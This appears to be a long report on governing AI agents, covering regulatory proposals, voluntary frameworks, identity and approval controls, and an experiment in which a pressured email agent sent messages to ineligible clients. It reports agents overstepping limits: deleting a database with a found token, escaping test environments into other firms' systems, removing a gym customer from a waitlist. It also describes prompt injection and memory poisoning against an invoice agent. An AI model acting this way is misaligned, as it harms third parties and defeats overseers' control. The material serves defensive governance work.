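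There is little evidence that patchy rules slow adoption by making people distrust AI. Mondaq's *DRCF Responsible AI Forum 2026* warns that such distrust will stall adoption, yet the use of agents at work has risen quickly under these rules. Some careful firms may well be holding back despite the overall rise, but adoption surveys do not identify them.

Even if uncertainty does deter such firms, a new statute is not the obvious remedy. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difficulty to how existing duties are divided, not to a lack of regulation. Each duty applies to a particular role or sector, while an agent's work may span several. Guidance could connect many of these duties, whereas a new statute would bring its own period of uncertainty, as the EU AI Act has done while companies wait for its technical standards.

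Together, the premises make a reasonable case for binding duties where an agent's mistakes harm people outside the company who cannot protect themselves, but a much weaker one for regulating agents that affect only their owner's systems.

### Four proposals

Mitchell and colleagues would rule out fully autonomous agents. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting how long an agent may act without a person. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes limiting an agent's "agency", which Boddy and Joseph hope to measure inside the model. Estonia's government has drafted a plan to register agents, which Daily Baltic describes in *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026).

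| Proposal | What it would require | Would it have prevented the PocketOS deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| No full autonomy (Mitchell and colleagues) | Developers keep every agent under some human control | Perhaps, depending on how one reads the definition |
| Limits on unsupervised action (Osogami) | Companies file a list of permitted actions, a maximum number of steps and evidence of safety | Only with a very low maximum, or a list that left out deletion |
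| Limits on measured agency (Boddy and Joseph) | Companies test agents and keep them below a limit for their field | Perhaps, if a less persistent agent had stopped at the credential error |
| Registration (Daily Baltic) | People register a code for the agent that acts for them | No, since everyone knew whose agent it was |

#### A ban on full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. They call for wide use of levels that classify agents by autonomy, technical and policy measures that preserve human control, and ways to verify that an agent stays within its limits, but they do not draft a statute. To those who want artificial general intelligence for its possible benefits, such as help with climate change, they reply that people should keep some control over it too.

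The paper's definition of a fully autonomous agent would be hard to write into law because it is inconsistent. The table of levels applies the term to any agent whose model creates and executes new code. That includes ordinary coding agents, which many companies use every day and evidently find useful. Elsewhere, the paper defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which is much narrower and might cover almost no openly sold products. A ban based on the table would affect a large existing industry, while the reach of a ban based on the narrower wording would depend on how well the constraints work.

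Their historical example also supports a more specific lesson than a general rule of human control: the people in control need independent evidence. During the Cold War, American computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way, and people discovered the error by checking one warning system against another. An employee who approves an agent's action after reading only the agent's own summary has no second source to check it against.

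#### Limits on unsupervised action

Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, is concerned with human extinction and irreversible global catastrophes. Osogami starts from a weakness in rules based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities when its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. But an agent can gain much of its ability later, by reasoning at length while it works, which a training threshold does not measure.

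Osogami would regulate an agent's sequence of actions instead. Inspectors cannot observe everything about the world in which an agent acts, but they can list and count its actions. In the simplest version, once there is enough evidence that all sequences of up to $T-1$ actions carry very low risk, regulators would allow sequences of up to $T$. After $T$ actions, the agent must stop or continue under close human supervision. The limit rises one step at a time as evidence accumulates. Osogami intends this to slow the growth of autonomy.

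Many companies could live with a low limit, since most of the agents that Pan and colleagues could assess already ran no more than ten steps without a person. The evidence would be harder to supply. An agent that can choose among $k$ actions at each step has

$$k^T$$

possible sequences of length $T$. With 20 actions and ten steps, that is about ten trillion. A company can test only a tiny sample, and safe results in the sample say little about a rare combination that nobody tried.

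Osogami accepts that the number of actions an agent takes is only a rough guide to danger. The proposed limit assumes that designers have already excluded any action that is harmful by itself, so that only combinations of actions can do harm. PocketOS, however, lost its database to a single request. For ordinary business use, the list of permitted actions would probably do more good than the limit on their number.

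Counting an agent's actions is also difficult. Osogami suggests counting only actions with outside effects, such as calls to an API, and letting companies define these actions. But a coding agent can put a hundred commands into one script and run it as a single action. Several agents can also divide up a task. Osogami would count their actions jointly, but has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. Osogami also leaves open how to ensure that an agent stops at its limit.

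#### Limits on measured agency

Boddy and Joseph try to separate how agentic a system is from how intelligent it is. They define agency by preference rigidity (how consistently the system keeps its preferences across tasks), independent operation (how far it proceeds without asking for clarification) and goal persistence (how it keeps pursuing a goal when something blocks it). The PocketOS agent showed goal persistence.

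They propose to measure these properties with probes, simple statistical tools that read a model's internal calculations. If $h$ is the list of numbers that represents the model's state at one stage of processing, the software would adjust it by

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is a direction associated with, say, persistence, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to push. A second probe would read the result, and the software would change $\alpha$ until the reading reached the chosen level. Earlier researchers had used a similar method to read and alter a chatbot's internal picture of its user's age and education.

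With such a measure, regulators could require tests before release and set a ceiling for all agents, with lower limits in sensitive fields. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher readings, much as car insurers once pushed manufacturers towards airbags. The measure might also have an advantage over watching an agent's behaviour, because a deceptive model's internal state may be harder to disguise than its output.

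All of this depends on a method that Boddy and Joseph have proposed but not yet tested on agents. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which most companies that build on a bought-in model do not have. The duty would therefore fall largely on model developers, who know least about how others will use the agent. Setting a legal limit or an insurance price would also require evidence that a given reading corresponds to a given amount of harm, which nobody has shown.

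#### Registration

A register of agents is meant to identify who each agent belongs to. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) calls for technical systems that handle attribution, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harmful actions. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* describes related proposals for agent IDs that users and auditors could look up.

Under Estonia's draft, a person could register an additional code for an agent that acts on their behalf, and the authorities could check the code in a shared register. The government first planned to let both individuals and companies register agents, and to allow several per person. It has since narrowed the plan to one agent per individual, so businesses would have to wait.

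Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of objections and called the draft potentially dangerous. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, argued that a code does not make an agent secure, and that the agent would also need a way to prove its identity and sign documents that is about as secure as a national ID card. If users gave broad powers to agents with weaker protection, he argued, the whole system could become less secure. Only the State Chancellery, and no ministry, had approved the draft by the deadline.

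Knowing who ran the anonymous agent would have helped the matplotlib volunteer it attacked, but its operator would probably not have registered it. Registration works better where a gatekeeper requires it, such as a bank that refuses payments from unregistered agents. Many NIST commenters wanted a private version of this, in which agents hold their own credentials that companies can limit and quickly revoke. Inside a company, this would also solve part of the problem of inherited permissions, which a public register would not address.

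### The case against new law

Opponents can point out that most of the harm agents do is already unlawful. A discriminatory rejection, for example, is unlawful even if an agent drafted it. According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, the four DRCF regulators all hold that existing UK rules on data protection, consumer protection, financial services and online safety apply to agents. In October 2026 an official at the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Neely (2026) quotes this in *AI agents* to argue that companies should name a responsible person for each agent now rather than wait for a new framework.

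Neely also notes the ICO's concession that current ways of training models are hard to reconcile with data protection law. The ICO said it was raising the limits of the law with the government, and it opened a call for evidence to shape guidance and a statutory code on agents. According to CMS's *The Mills Review*, a review for the UK financial regulator found the framework broadly sound but likely to come under strain as agents gain autonomy. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers. Existing law could therefore cover most harms and still leave out important cases.

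Another objection is that statutes age quickly. The training-compute threshold, for example, made sense when most of a model's ability came from training. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a US think tank that favours light regulation, cites the "pace problem" in its comments to NIST. It recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a product under a regulator's supervision, to settle uncertainty.

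The objection that laws soon go out of date is strongest against those that name a technology or set a numerical threshold. Data protection law predates LLM agents, and regulators can apply it to them because its duties are general, but general duties leave companies asking for clarity. Britain prefers broad rules with better guidance, which need constant interpretation but stay current longer than precise ones.

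Compliance also costs small firms more in proportion to their size. ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned NIST that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut small developers out. Wallsten and Lam take the point seriously but see no major problem yet. They worry more about the choice of a single design for agent identity, because every other firm would then have to build around it and the company behind it would gain a lasting advantage.

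Both voluntary standards and statutes carry that risk. Vague law also hurts small firms, because they cannot easily pay someone to interpret it. Exempting low-risk uses would address their problem better than exempting companies by size, since a five-person firm can run an agent that rejects thousands of job applicants.

### Self-regulation

Industry could also write and enforce its own rules. BBB National Programs' *Agentic AI* compares this self-regulation with government regulation and with co-regulation, in which public authorities set broad duties and industry works out the details. Banks already work under co-regulation when they write detailed procedures to meet a regulator's general rules on risk. BBB National Programs is a US nonprofit that runs self-regulation schemes, including one for advertising, so it has an interest in how self-regulation compares.

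Its main argument is that an industry body can change a code quickly, without waiting for a legislature. Such a body can also deal with matters too specific for a statute, such as how to settle a dispute when a transaction between two companies' agents goes wrong. In *Embracing AI Accountability as a Competitive Advantage*, the organisation adds that an investigation after the event often comes too late to preserve trust.

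Self-regulation depends on who joins and on what happens to members who break the rules. A careless company can stay out, and the people affected usually have no say in the code. Advocates of self-regulation partly accept these limits. BBB National Programs calls it "the first, fastest line of defense" and says that it does not replace public oversight. A participant in an industry summit, writing in the Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *Reflections from the 2025 Soft Law Summit* (2025), concluded that such schemes work best when they earn legitimacy through accountability. An industry code would need published decisions and real penalties to be accountable in this way, and having them would make it easier to argue for backing the code with law.

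### When AI companies ask for oversight

In July 2026 several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, reported that agents had got out of control during tests and entered other companies' systems. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would welcome safety requirements for laboratories developing frontier AI, the most advanced models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the pace of development needed to slow down. Only Altman's statement directly concerns requirements, since companies could in principle slow down without a new law.

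Large companies may support regulation out of self-interest, because they can afford to comply with rules that would keep smaller rivals out and may hope to shape those rules themselves. Wallsten and Lam thought such regulatory capture unlikely among the NIST commenters because they came from so many parts of the industry, but that reasoning may not hold for frontier models, which only a few companies develop.

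A rule can be worth having even if a company supports it for commercial reasons, but suspicion of such a motive is a reason to have someone other than the company write it. That may be difficult because, as the lawyer Fiona Phillips told the International Bar Association, governments lack the companies' technical expertise and knowledge of what happens inside the models. A UK parliamentary committee has called for an independent AI oversight body established by statute, though it was concerned more with biometric data and deepfakes than with agents.

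According to the International Bar Association, the Trump administration began in 2025 by largely dismantling the safeguards that President Biden had introduced, which it described as barriers to innovation. Daryl Flack of Avella Security warned that when anything that slows development counts as a barrier, companies can easily leave security and accountability until later.

After the July incidents, OpenAI promised more isolated test environments and stricter requirements on alignment, meaning how far a model acts as its developer intends. Anthropic paused training in late July and built a tool that scans a model's actions and automatically blocks apparent attempts to escape a test. These measures are voluntary and concern how developers train and test models. They do not apply to the many smaller providers and deployers who decide which tools an agent can use, which credentials it can find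 and when it has to ask a person.

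## Voluntary frameworks for limiting and supervising a delegated task

Providers and deployers can find advice on limiting and supervising a delegated task in voluntary frameworks. The government of Singapore has published a detailed framework for agents, which builds on older frameworks for AI in general. For example, a manufacturer that receives 2,000 invoices a month could apply this advice when it delegates them to an agent. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the purchase order and the delivery record, and triggers a payment if they match.

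### General frameworks for managing AI

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and grouped the work of managing AI risks into four functions. To *govern*, an organisation assigns responsibility for AI risks and keeps an inventory of its AI systems. To *map*, it describes what a system is for and whom it could affect. To *measure*, it tests the system and tracks the risks it has found. To *manage*, it decides which risks to deal with first and makes sure somebody can switch the system off. A company can adopt as much of the framework as it likes, and nobody certifies the result.

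ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is more formal. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning an organisation's policies and routines for running its AI work. A company that wants a certificate must adopt an AI policy, assign roles, and assess both the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people. It must also choose controls, justify any it leaves out, and audit itself regularly. An outside auditor then checks all this. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, so a certified manufacturer could still give its invoice agent an access token for all of the company's accounts.

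Both documents date from a time when most companies used AI to make predictions or generate text for a person to act on. Their definitions of an AI system are broad enough to include agents, so their general requirements apply to agents too. But neither explains how to give an agent its own identity, which tool calls need a person's approval, or how to undo a payment. Because they are general, they have stayed usable as the technology changed, but each company has to work out the engineering itself.

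In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (December 2023), Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an early set of seven practices for agents: checking that an agent suits the task, limiting its actions and requiring approval for some of them, giving it cautious defaults, making its activity visible to users, monitoring it automatically, making it traceable to a person or company, and keeping the ability to interrupt it. Most recommendations in later frameworks are more detailed versions of these practices.

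### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote its framework for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build them or buy them. The law firm Rahmat Lim's *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) dates the launch to the World Economic Forum in January 2026. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has four dimensions:

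- **Assess and bound the risks upfront.** The company decides whether the task suits an agent, and limits the tools, data and systems the agent can reach.
- **Make humans meaningfully accountable.** It settles who answers for what, both inside the company and among its suppliers, and chooses which steps need a person's approval.
- **Implement technical controls and processes.** It builds the limits into software, tests the agent, introduces it gradually and monitors it afterwards.
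- **Enable end-user responsibility.** It tells people what the agent can do and whom to contact when it fails, and trains the staff who work with it.

IMDA also separates an agent's autonomy from its action-space, the actions its tools and permissions allow. An invoice-processing agent that follows a strict checklist has little autonomy, but it can still do great damage if its permissions let it pay anyone any amount.

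Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA expanded the framework to cover risks that arise when agents interact, such as one agent granting refunds that another is trying to block. It also told companies to consider the complexity of the whole system and their reliance on outside suppliers when they assess risk. It added advice on keeping human reviewers attentive, managing changes to an agent and preserving employees' skills. It also compared limits written into an agent's instructions with limits that software enforces, and it prefers enforced limits for riskier actions.

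The update also added many company case studies. They show how firms interpret the advice, but they are weak evidence that it works, because the firms are describing their own systems, some of them sell the technology, and they rarely report how often their agents fail.

### OWASP's list of risks

Before choosing controls, the manufacturer needs to know which risks they should prevent. In December 2025, OWASP, an international community of software security specialists, published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a list of ten risks compiled with input from more than 100 researchers and practitioners (OWASP, 2025). The table illustrates these risks with hypothetical examples involving the invoice agent.

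| Risk | What it could mean for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Hidden text in an invoice directs the payment to another account |
| Tool misuse | A payment request times out, the agent sends it again, and the supplier gets paid twice |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent runs under the finance director's account and opens the payroll |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | A compromised tool for reading PDFs changes the bank details |
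| Unexpected code execution | An attachment causes the agent to run an attacker's code |
| Memory poisoning | A false note about a supplier's new bank account misdirects every later payment |
| Insecure communication between agents | A forged message from the "purchasing agent" confirms an order nobody made |
| Cascading failures | A wrong exchange rate passes into payments, forecasts and automatic reorders |
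| Exploitation of human trust | A fluent explanation persuades a reviewer to approve a fraudulent invoice |
| Rogue agents | The agent hides a failed payment or keeps acting outside its task |

Several of these risks can start with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. An invoice agent is especially exposed because it reads documents from outsiders, and a language model cannot reliably distinguish the company's instructions from a supplier's text. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that OWASP recommends "least agency", a counterpart to least privilege in which an agent should have no more autonomy than its task needs.

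### A stated purpose

The manufacturer first has to decide what the agent is for and whether the task suits an agent. IMDA suggests weighing how much harm a mistake could do and how likely mistakes are. The harm depends on how well the field tolerates errors, what data the agent can access, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Mistakes become more likely with greater autonomy, more complex tasks and more exposure to outside systems. The invoice agent is risky by most of these measures because it moves money, works with outsiders' documents and takes actions that are hard to reverse.

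One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can turn such an assessment into rules. Dayos, which sells automation software, scored each type of request to its own IT help desk by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, such as corrections to how two systems exchange data, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Under a similar scheme, the manufacturer could let its agent match invoices and flag discrepancies on its own, have it prepare payments for a person to release, and keep it away from suppliers' bank details.

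A weakness of the Dayos scheme is that the company treats password resets and access requests as fully reversible and has the user who made the request confirm the agent's solution. If that user is an impostor, an administrator can withdraw the access but cannot undo the impostor's having read the information. Reversibility is therefore a poor guide unless it covers the consequences of an action as well as the action itself.

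The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, is stricter and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that pays suppliers hardly fits that description, yet IMDA's case studies include a company whose agent runs the payroll. The agencies may be more cautious because their readers include governments and operators of critical infrastructure. A manufacturer could come close to satisfying both sets of guidance by having the agent check the invoices and ordinary software pay them after a person approves the payments. This would probably still save much of the clerical work.

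A badly worded goal can cause trouble even without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. An invoice agent told to clear the backlog by Friday might approve doubtful invoices. Where a task has a set procedure, IMDA recommends building the sequence of steps into the software. The software would then compare every invoice with its purchase order, whatever the model generates.

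An agent's purpose can also drift. IMDA advises companies to decide in advance which changes will trigger a new review, such as a model update, an added tool or a drop in performance. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners constructed a scenario in which nobody carried out such a review. An organisation set up an agent to approve purchases and write to vendors, and over time other agents came to rely on its output and trust whatever it did.

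### Identity and permissions

In the scenario, an organisation avoids friction by giving an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then sends requests that the agent carries out with its own broad permissions, changing contracts and approving payments. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few rights gets a trusted program to do what they could not do themselves. The fraud triggers no alert because every request comes from a trusted agent.

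IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically. A person or department should answer for that identity, and a central register should list it. The agent's permissions should cover only the task, expire after a set time or session, and not exceed those of the person who granted them. A colleague could still use access that an agent inherited from its creator, so the system that holds the data also has to check who is making the request.

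#### Delegating access without lending a login

Many companies let the agent log in as an employee, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo. The post argues that this destroys accountability. If the invoice agent uses an accounts clerk's password, its actions appear in the payment system as the clerk's.

Delegated authorisation avoids this. It often relies on OAuth 2.0, an established standard for giving one program limited access to another. In outline, it works like this:

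1. The company registers the agent under an identity of its own.
2. The clerk logs in to an authorisation server and approves particular rights for the agent. The agent never receives the password.
3. The server issues the agent a token, which can specify the agent, the person it acts for, what it may do, which system should accept it and when it expires.
4. The payment system checks the token with each request and refuses anything outside its limits.

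| | Borrowed login | Delegated authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Who appears to be acting | The clerk | The agent, on the clerk's behalf |
| What the agent can do | Everything the clerk can do | What the clerk approved |
| How to end its access | Change the clerk's password | Revoke the token or let it expire |
| What the log shows | Someone used the clerk's account | This agent acted with the clerk's authority |

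Tokens can still leak. Anyone who holds an ordinary "bearer" token can use it, which is why the agent at PocketOS could use one it found in an unrelated file. NIST recommends short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens and points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, a technique that requires the holder to prove it also has a secret key, so that a stray token is useless on its own. The post warns that even an agent with strict limits may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access, so a company has to clean up old tokens everywhere, including in systems the agent was never meant to touch.

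IMDA's payroll example shows how narrow a delegation can be. At Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, the HR director issues the agent a digital credential before each monthly payroll. The credential specifies which employee records the agent can use, the contribution rates and the limits on expense claims, and it caps the total transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Salary figures and bank details stay in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area of a computer's hardware, and the agent handles only reference codes. The hardware checks each action against the credential and blocks any that exceed it.

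A spending ceiling suits payroll because the company knows in advance roughly how much it will pay and to whom. Invoices vary much more, so the manufacturer would need a higher ceiling, and a forged invoice for €4,000 would fit under it. A list of approved payees would catch more fraud, provided the agent cannot edit the list. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend dividing duties between agents with separate roles and forbidding agents to change their own permissions.

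#### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST began to address agents directly in February 2026, when its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three pillars: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised institutions to take part early, before the standards influence procurement requirements and supervisors' actions.

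The same month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project that would use commercial products to apply existing identity standards to agents. Their concept paper consists largely of questions. One is how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. Another is who decides, when an agent combines data from several sources, how sensitive the combined answer is and whether the user may see it. Booth and colleagues restrict the first stage to agents inside an organisation, where the organisation has more control. That stage would cover the manufacturer's own agent but not a supplier's agent that contacts it from outside.

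The paper received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which runs the project, has since released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. NIST has not yet published its planned practice guide. For now, companies have to work from existing standards and whatever their software vendors offer.

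### Human approval

IMDA recommends that a person approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments. It recommends the same for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its task. The EU AI Act legally requires human oversight for some AI systems.

If the manufacturer required approval for every payment, someone would have to approve about 100 each working day. If the agent also asked before opening each attachment and supplier record, the total would rise to 300 prompts a day, or roughly one every minute and a half, and few people would read them all carefully.

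NIST compares an agent that asks for approval too often to an attack in which criminals send an employee repeated login prompts until the person approves one without thinking. The agent's requests create the same habit without an attacker. This may be worse than having no approval step, because the records will show that a person authorised each action when nobody considered it.

IMDA suggests watching for this by tracking how quickly reviewers respond and how often they reject or change what the agent proposes, which it calls the override rate. A low override rate may mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping, but it may also mean that the agent is good at its job. Let $e$ be the share of proposed payments that are wrong and $c$ the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. If the reviewer never rejects a correct payment, the override rate is

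$$r = e \times c$$

An override rate of 0.25% could mean that the agent makes one mistake in 400 payments and the reviewer catches them all. It could also mean that the agent makes one mistake in 100 and the reviewer catches only a quarter of them, so 15 wrong payments go out each month. To tell which, the company has to measure $c$, the share of mistakes the reviewer catches, separately, for instance by adding invoices with known errors to the queue.

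Approval requests also need to be informative. IMDA advises keeping them short and clear. The agent is a poor choice to write them, since OWASP warns that "confident, polished explanations" have misled people into approving harmful actions. Ordinary software could instead show the reviewer evidence that has not passed through the model, such as the invoice beside the order and the bank details on file, with any differences highlighted.

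Companies can also reduce the number of approval prompts. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's examples, can read files without approval but needs permission to edit them. Users can permanently approve a type of command, but the software prompts them again if a familiar command contains a suspicious addition. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, lets developers run agents in sandboxes, closed environments where some commands need no approval. Sandboxing seems the more promising approach because it removes prompts by limiting the damage a mistake can do.

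NIST also mentions a "flight plan", a set of actions that a person approves in advance. This would help only if software enforced the plan, since an agent can change its plan partway through, as the PocketOS agent did.

For invoices, the manufacturer could have a person release small payments to known suppliers in one daily batch, and require individual approval when the amount is large, the payee is new or the bank details have changed. Fraudsters who learned the threshold would bill just below it, so a person should also check a random sample of the small payments. IMDA recommends refusing an action by default when no reviewer is available. This suits invoices because a late payment is usually easier to correct than a wrong one.

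### An audit trail

After a wrong payment, the manufacturer will want to know which invoice the agent read, which tools it called and with what inputs, on whose authority it acted, who approved the payment, and what evidence the approver saw. IMDA recommends giving priority to high-risk actions such as financial transactions and ensuring that nobody can delete the record of a failure.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also say that agents should have no write access to the logs. They illustrate the risk with another scenario, in which an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it and nothing checks whether the insider is authorized to give such an order.

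A log can be misleading even if nobody has tampered with it. In the procurement scenario, the entries look legitimate because the trusted agent did make the requests. Booth and colleagues ask how to tie each action to a person's authorisation so firmly that nobody can later deny it, a property called non-repudiation. Terminal 3 tries to achieve this by recording every step, including blocked actions, in a ledger designed to reveal any alteration. Such a ledger can prove that the agent paid a particular account, but not that the company owed the money.

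A model's written reasoning can provide clues, but IMDA cautions that it may not faithfully explain the agent's actions.

The amount of material is another problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents produce very large logs, much of them repetitive, and that tools may act outside the part of the system that the company monitors. Checking a random sample is cheaper, but it often misses rare errors. Suppose five of the month's 2,000 payments are fraudulent and an auditor checks 50 at random. The chance of finding at least one of the five is only about

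$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{50}{2000}\right)^5 \approx 0.12$$

The auditor would probably do better to start with new payees, changed bank details and amounts just below the approval threshold, and use the random sample to look for problems nobody anticipated.

### Stopping and reversing the action

IMDA recommends that companies be able to take an agent offline, and that software halt it automatically when, for example, it attempts unauthorised access. The stop must work even if the agent does not follow an instruction to halt. If the manufacturer revokes the agent's token, the payment system will refuse its requests whatever the model generates. Someone also has to deal with queued payments and any sub-agents that have their own tokens.

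Undoing what an agent has already done is harder. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend being able to restore an earlier version of the agent, one that behaved well, but this does not return money that the faulty version sent. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a case reported by ABC News, in which an agent made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The agent also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. Its user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the other customer had no say in it.

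Bank transfers are often just as hard to reverse, because the manufacturer may need the recipient's cooperation to get the money back once it has arrived. To leave time for catching mistakes, the agent could schedule payments for the next day, and ordinary software would send them unless somebody cancelled them. Railway's 48-hour window for restoring deleted volumes similarly leaves time to undo a mistake. A day's delay matters little when invoices are due in 30 days, but it would be impractical for an agent that has to respond to a cyberattack. It also helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time.

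A company may also hesitate to stop an agent it can no longer do without. IMDA warns that employees can lose basic skills as agents take over entry-level work, until nobody knows how to run an important process by hand. The manufacturer could have its staff process some invoices themselves each month, so that they could take over if the agent failed and stay in practice at recognising a bad invoice.

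## An experiment on whether written limits keep an agent within its task

Official frameworks advise companies to state what an agent is for, limit its tools, check its actions and keep a log, but they offer little evidence of how much each measure helps. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, tested a version of each of these measures on an agent that sends emails for a small investment firm. The firm and its clients are fictional, and the test system recorded the emails instead of sending them.

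### The firm, the task and the manager

The imaginary firm, Meridian Bay Capital, has 38 staff in Hong Kong and manages about HK$1.4 billion. It has no security team, and an outside consultant handles compliance two days a month. Its agent can search a database of 415 contacts, look up portfolios, open shared documents and send email. A manager asks the agent to send out the quarterly performance updates.

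A contact may receive the update only by meeting three conditions:

- The contact is a current client.
- The contact is a Professional Investor, a legal category for wealthy or institutional investors.
- The contact has consented to direct marketing. In Hong Kong, using personal data for direct marketing without consent is an offence that carries up to three years in prison.

In the main version of the database, only 14 of the 415 contacts meet all three. The records are messy, as a small firm's often are. Some people appear twice with conflicting details, and for some clients only a free-text note indicates investor status. Voroshilov counted anyone with conflicting records as ineligible, because a regulator would expect the firm to prove eligibility.

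The agent received one of two sets of standing instructions. The specified version described the task and named the three limits in a single sentence. The vague version said only that the agent "helps the team with client communications and quarterly reporting". Voroshilov argues that small firms often deploy agents with vague instructions, while only a compliance officer knows the real limits.

Each time the agent reported that it had finished, the simulated manager complained that the agent had reached too few people. The manager sent three such messages in some runs and six in others. In the most forceful, the manager demanded "a serious number by end of day" and told the agent to use what was in the system. The manager never named an ineligible group, lifted a limit or gave permission to ignore one. If the agent asked whom to include, the manager left it to the agent's judgement.

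### What the agent did under pressure

The agent could search too widely and retrieve people who did not meet the limits (which Voroshilov calls query drift), and it could then email them (action drift). Only action drift counts as a breach here.

| Instructions | Pressure | Runs | Searched too widely | Emailed ineligible people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | None | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Specified | Three messages | 15 | 15 | 2 |
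| Specified | Six messages | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Vague | Six messages | 15 | 15 | 13 |

Even without pressure, one to five recipients per run had conflicting records, so the firm could not have proved they were eligible. Voroshilov attributes these cases to bad data and leaves them out of the drift counts.

Under sustained pressure, the agent searched too widely in every run, whichever instructions it had. The written limits reduced breaches at the next step, when it decided whom to email. With six messages pressuring it, the agent committed a breach at this step in 4 of 15 runs with the limits and in 13 of 15 without them.

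In the abstract, Voroshilov gives a lower figure for the written limits, reporting that the agent refused six requests in a row and breached in two of 15 runs. In the full results, those two breaches come from the three-message condition. All the vague runs used six messages, so the matched comparison is their 13 breaches against four in the six-message runs with written limits.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap this large if the instructions made no difference. Of the 30 runs, 17 ended in a breach. If the wording had no effect, those 17 would fall at random across the two groups of 15, and the probability that exactly $x$ of them fell in the specified group would be

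$$P(x) = \frac{\binom{15}{x}\binom{15}{17-x}}{\binom{30}{17}}$$

For $x = 4$ this is $1{,}365 \times 105 / 119{,}759{,}850$, or about 0.00120. Adding the more extreme results, $x = 3$ and $x = 2$, brings the total to 0.00125. Doubling this total, to allow for an equally large gap in the other direction, gives a two-sided $p$ of about 0.0025, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The abstract's figure would have given a $p$ of about 0.00015 and made the evidence look much stronger than it is.

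The same test on the two specified conditions, 2 of 15 against 4 of 15, gives a $p$-value of about 0.65. The experiment is too small to show whether three extra messages matter.

The test accounts only for chance variation between runs. All the specified runs used one sentence and all the vague runs used another, so the result could depend on those particular wordings.

The breaches also differed in size. When the agent breached the written limits, it emailed 31 people, 17 more than it should have. The extra 17 seem to have been clients whose professional status appeared only in the notes, and a human assistant might have included them too. In the worst run with vague instructions, it emailed 220 people, of whom 14 were eligible. The abstract gives 94% as the share without demonstrable consent, but that is the share who failed at least one of the three conditions. Consent was missing for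 131 people, or about 60%. The agent also did the assigned job badly in the next two largest runs, where it emailed 115 and 72 people but reached only five and three of the 14 eligible clients.

Ignorance of the law does not seem to explain the agent's behaviour in the vague runs. When the limits were written down, the agent argued with the manager at length, and in one run it cited Hong Kong's privacy law by name although its instructions did not mention it. In another, it wrote, "The size of the database is not the relevant measure". Voroshilov treats these passages as a record of the agent's behaviour, not of its reasons.

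### Which limit the agent gave up
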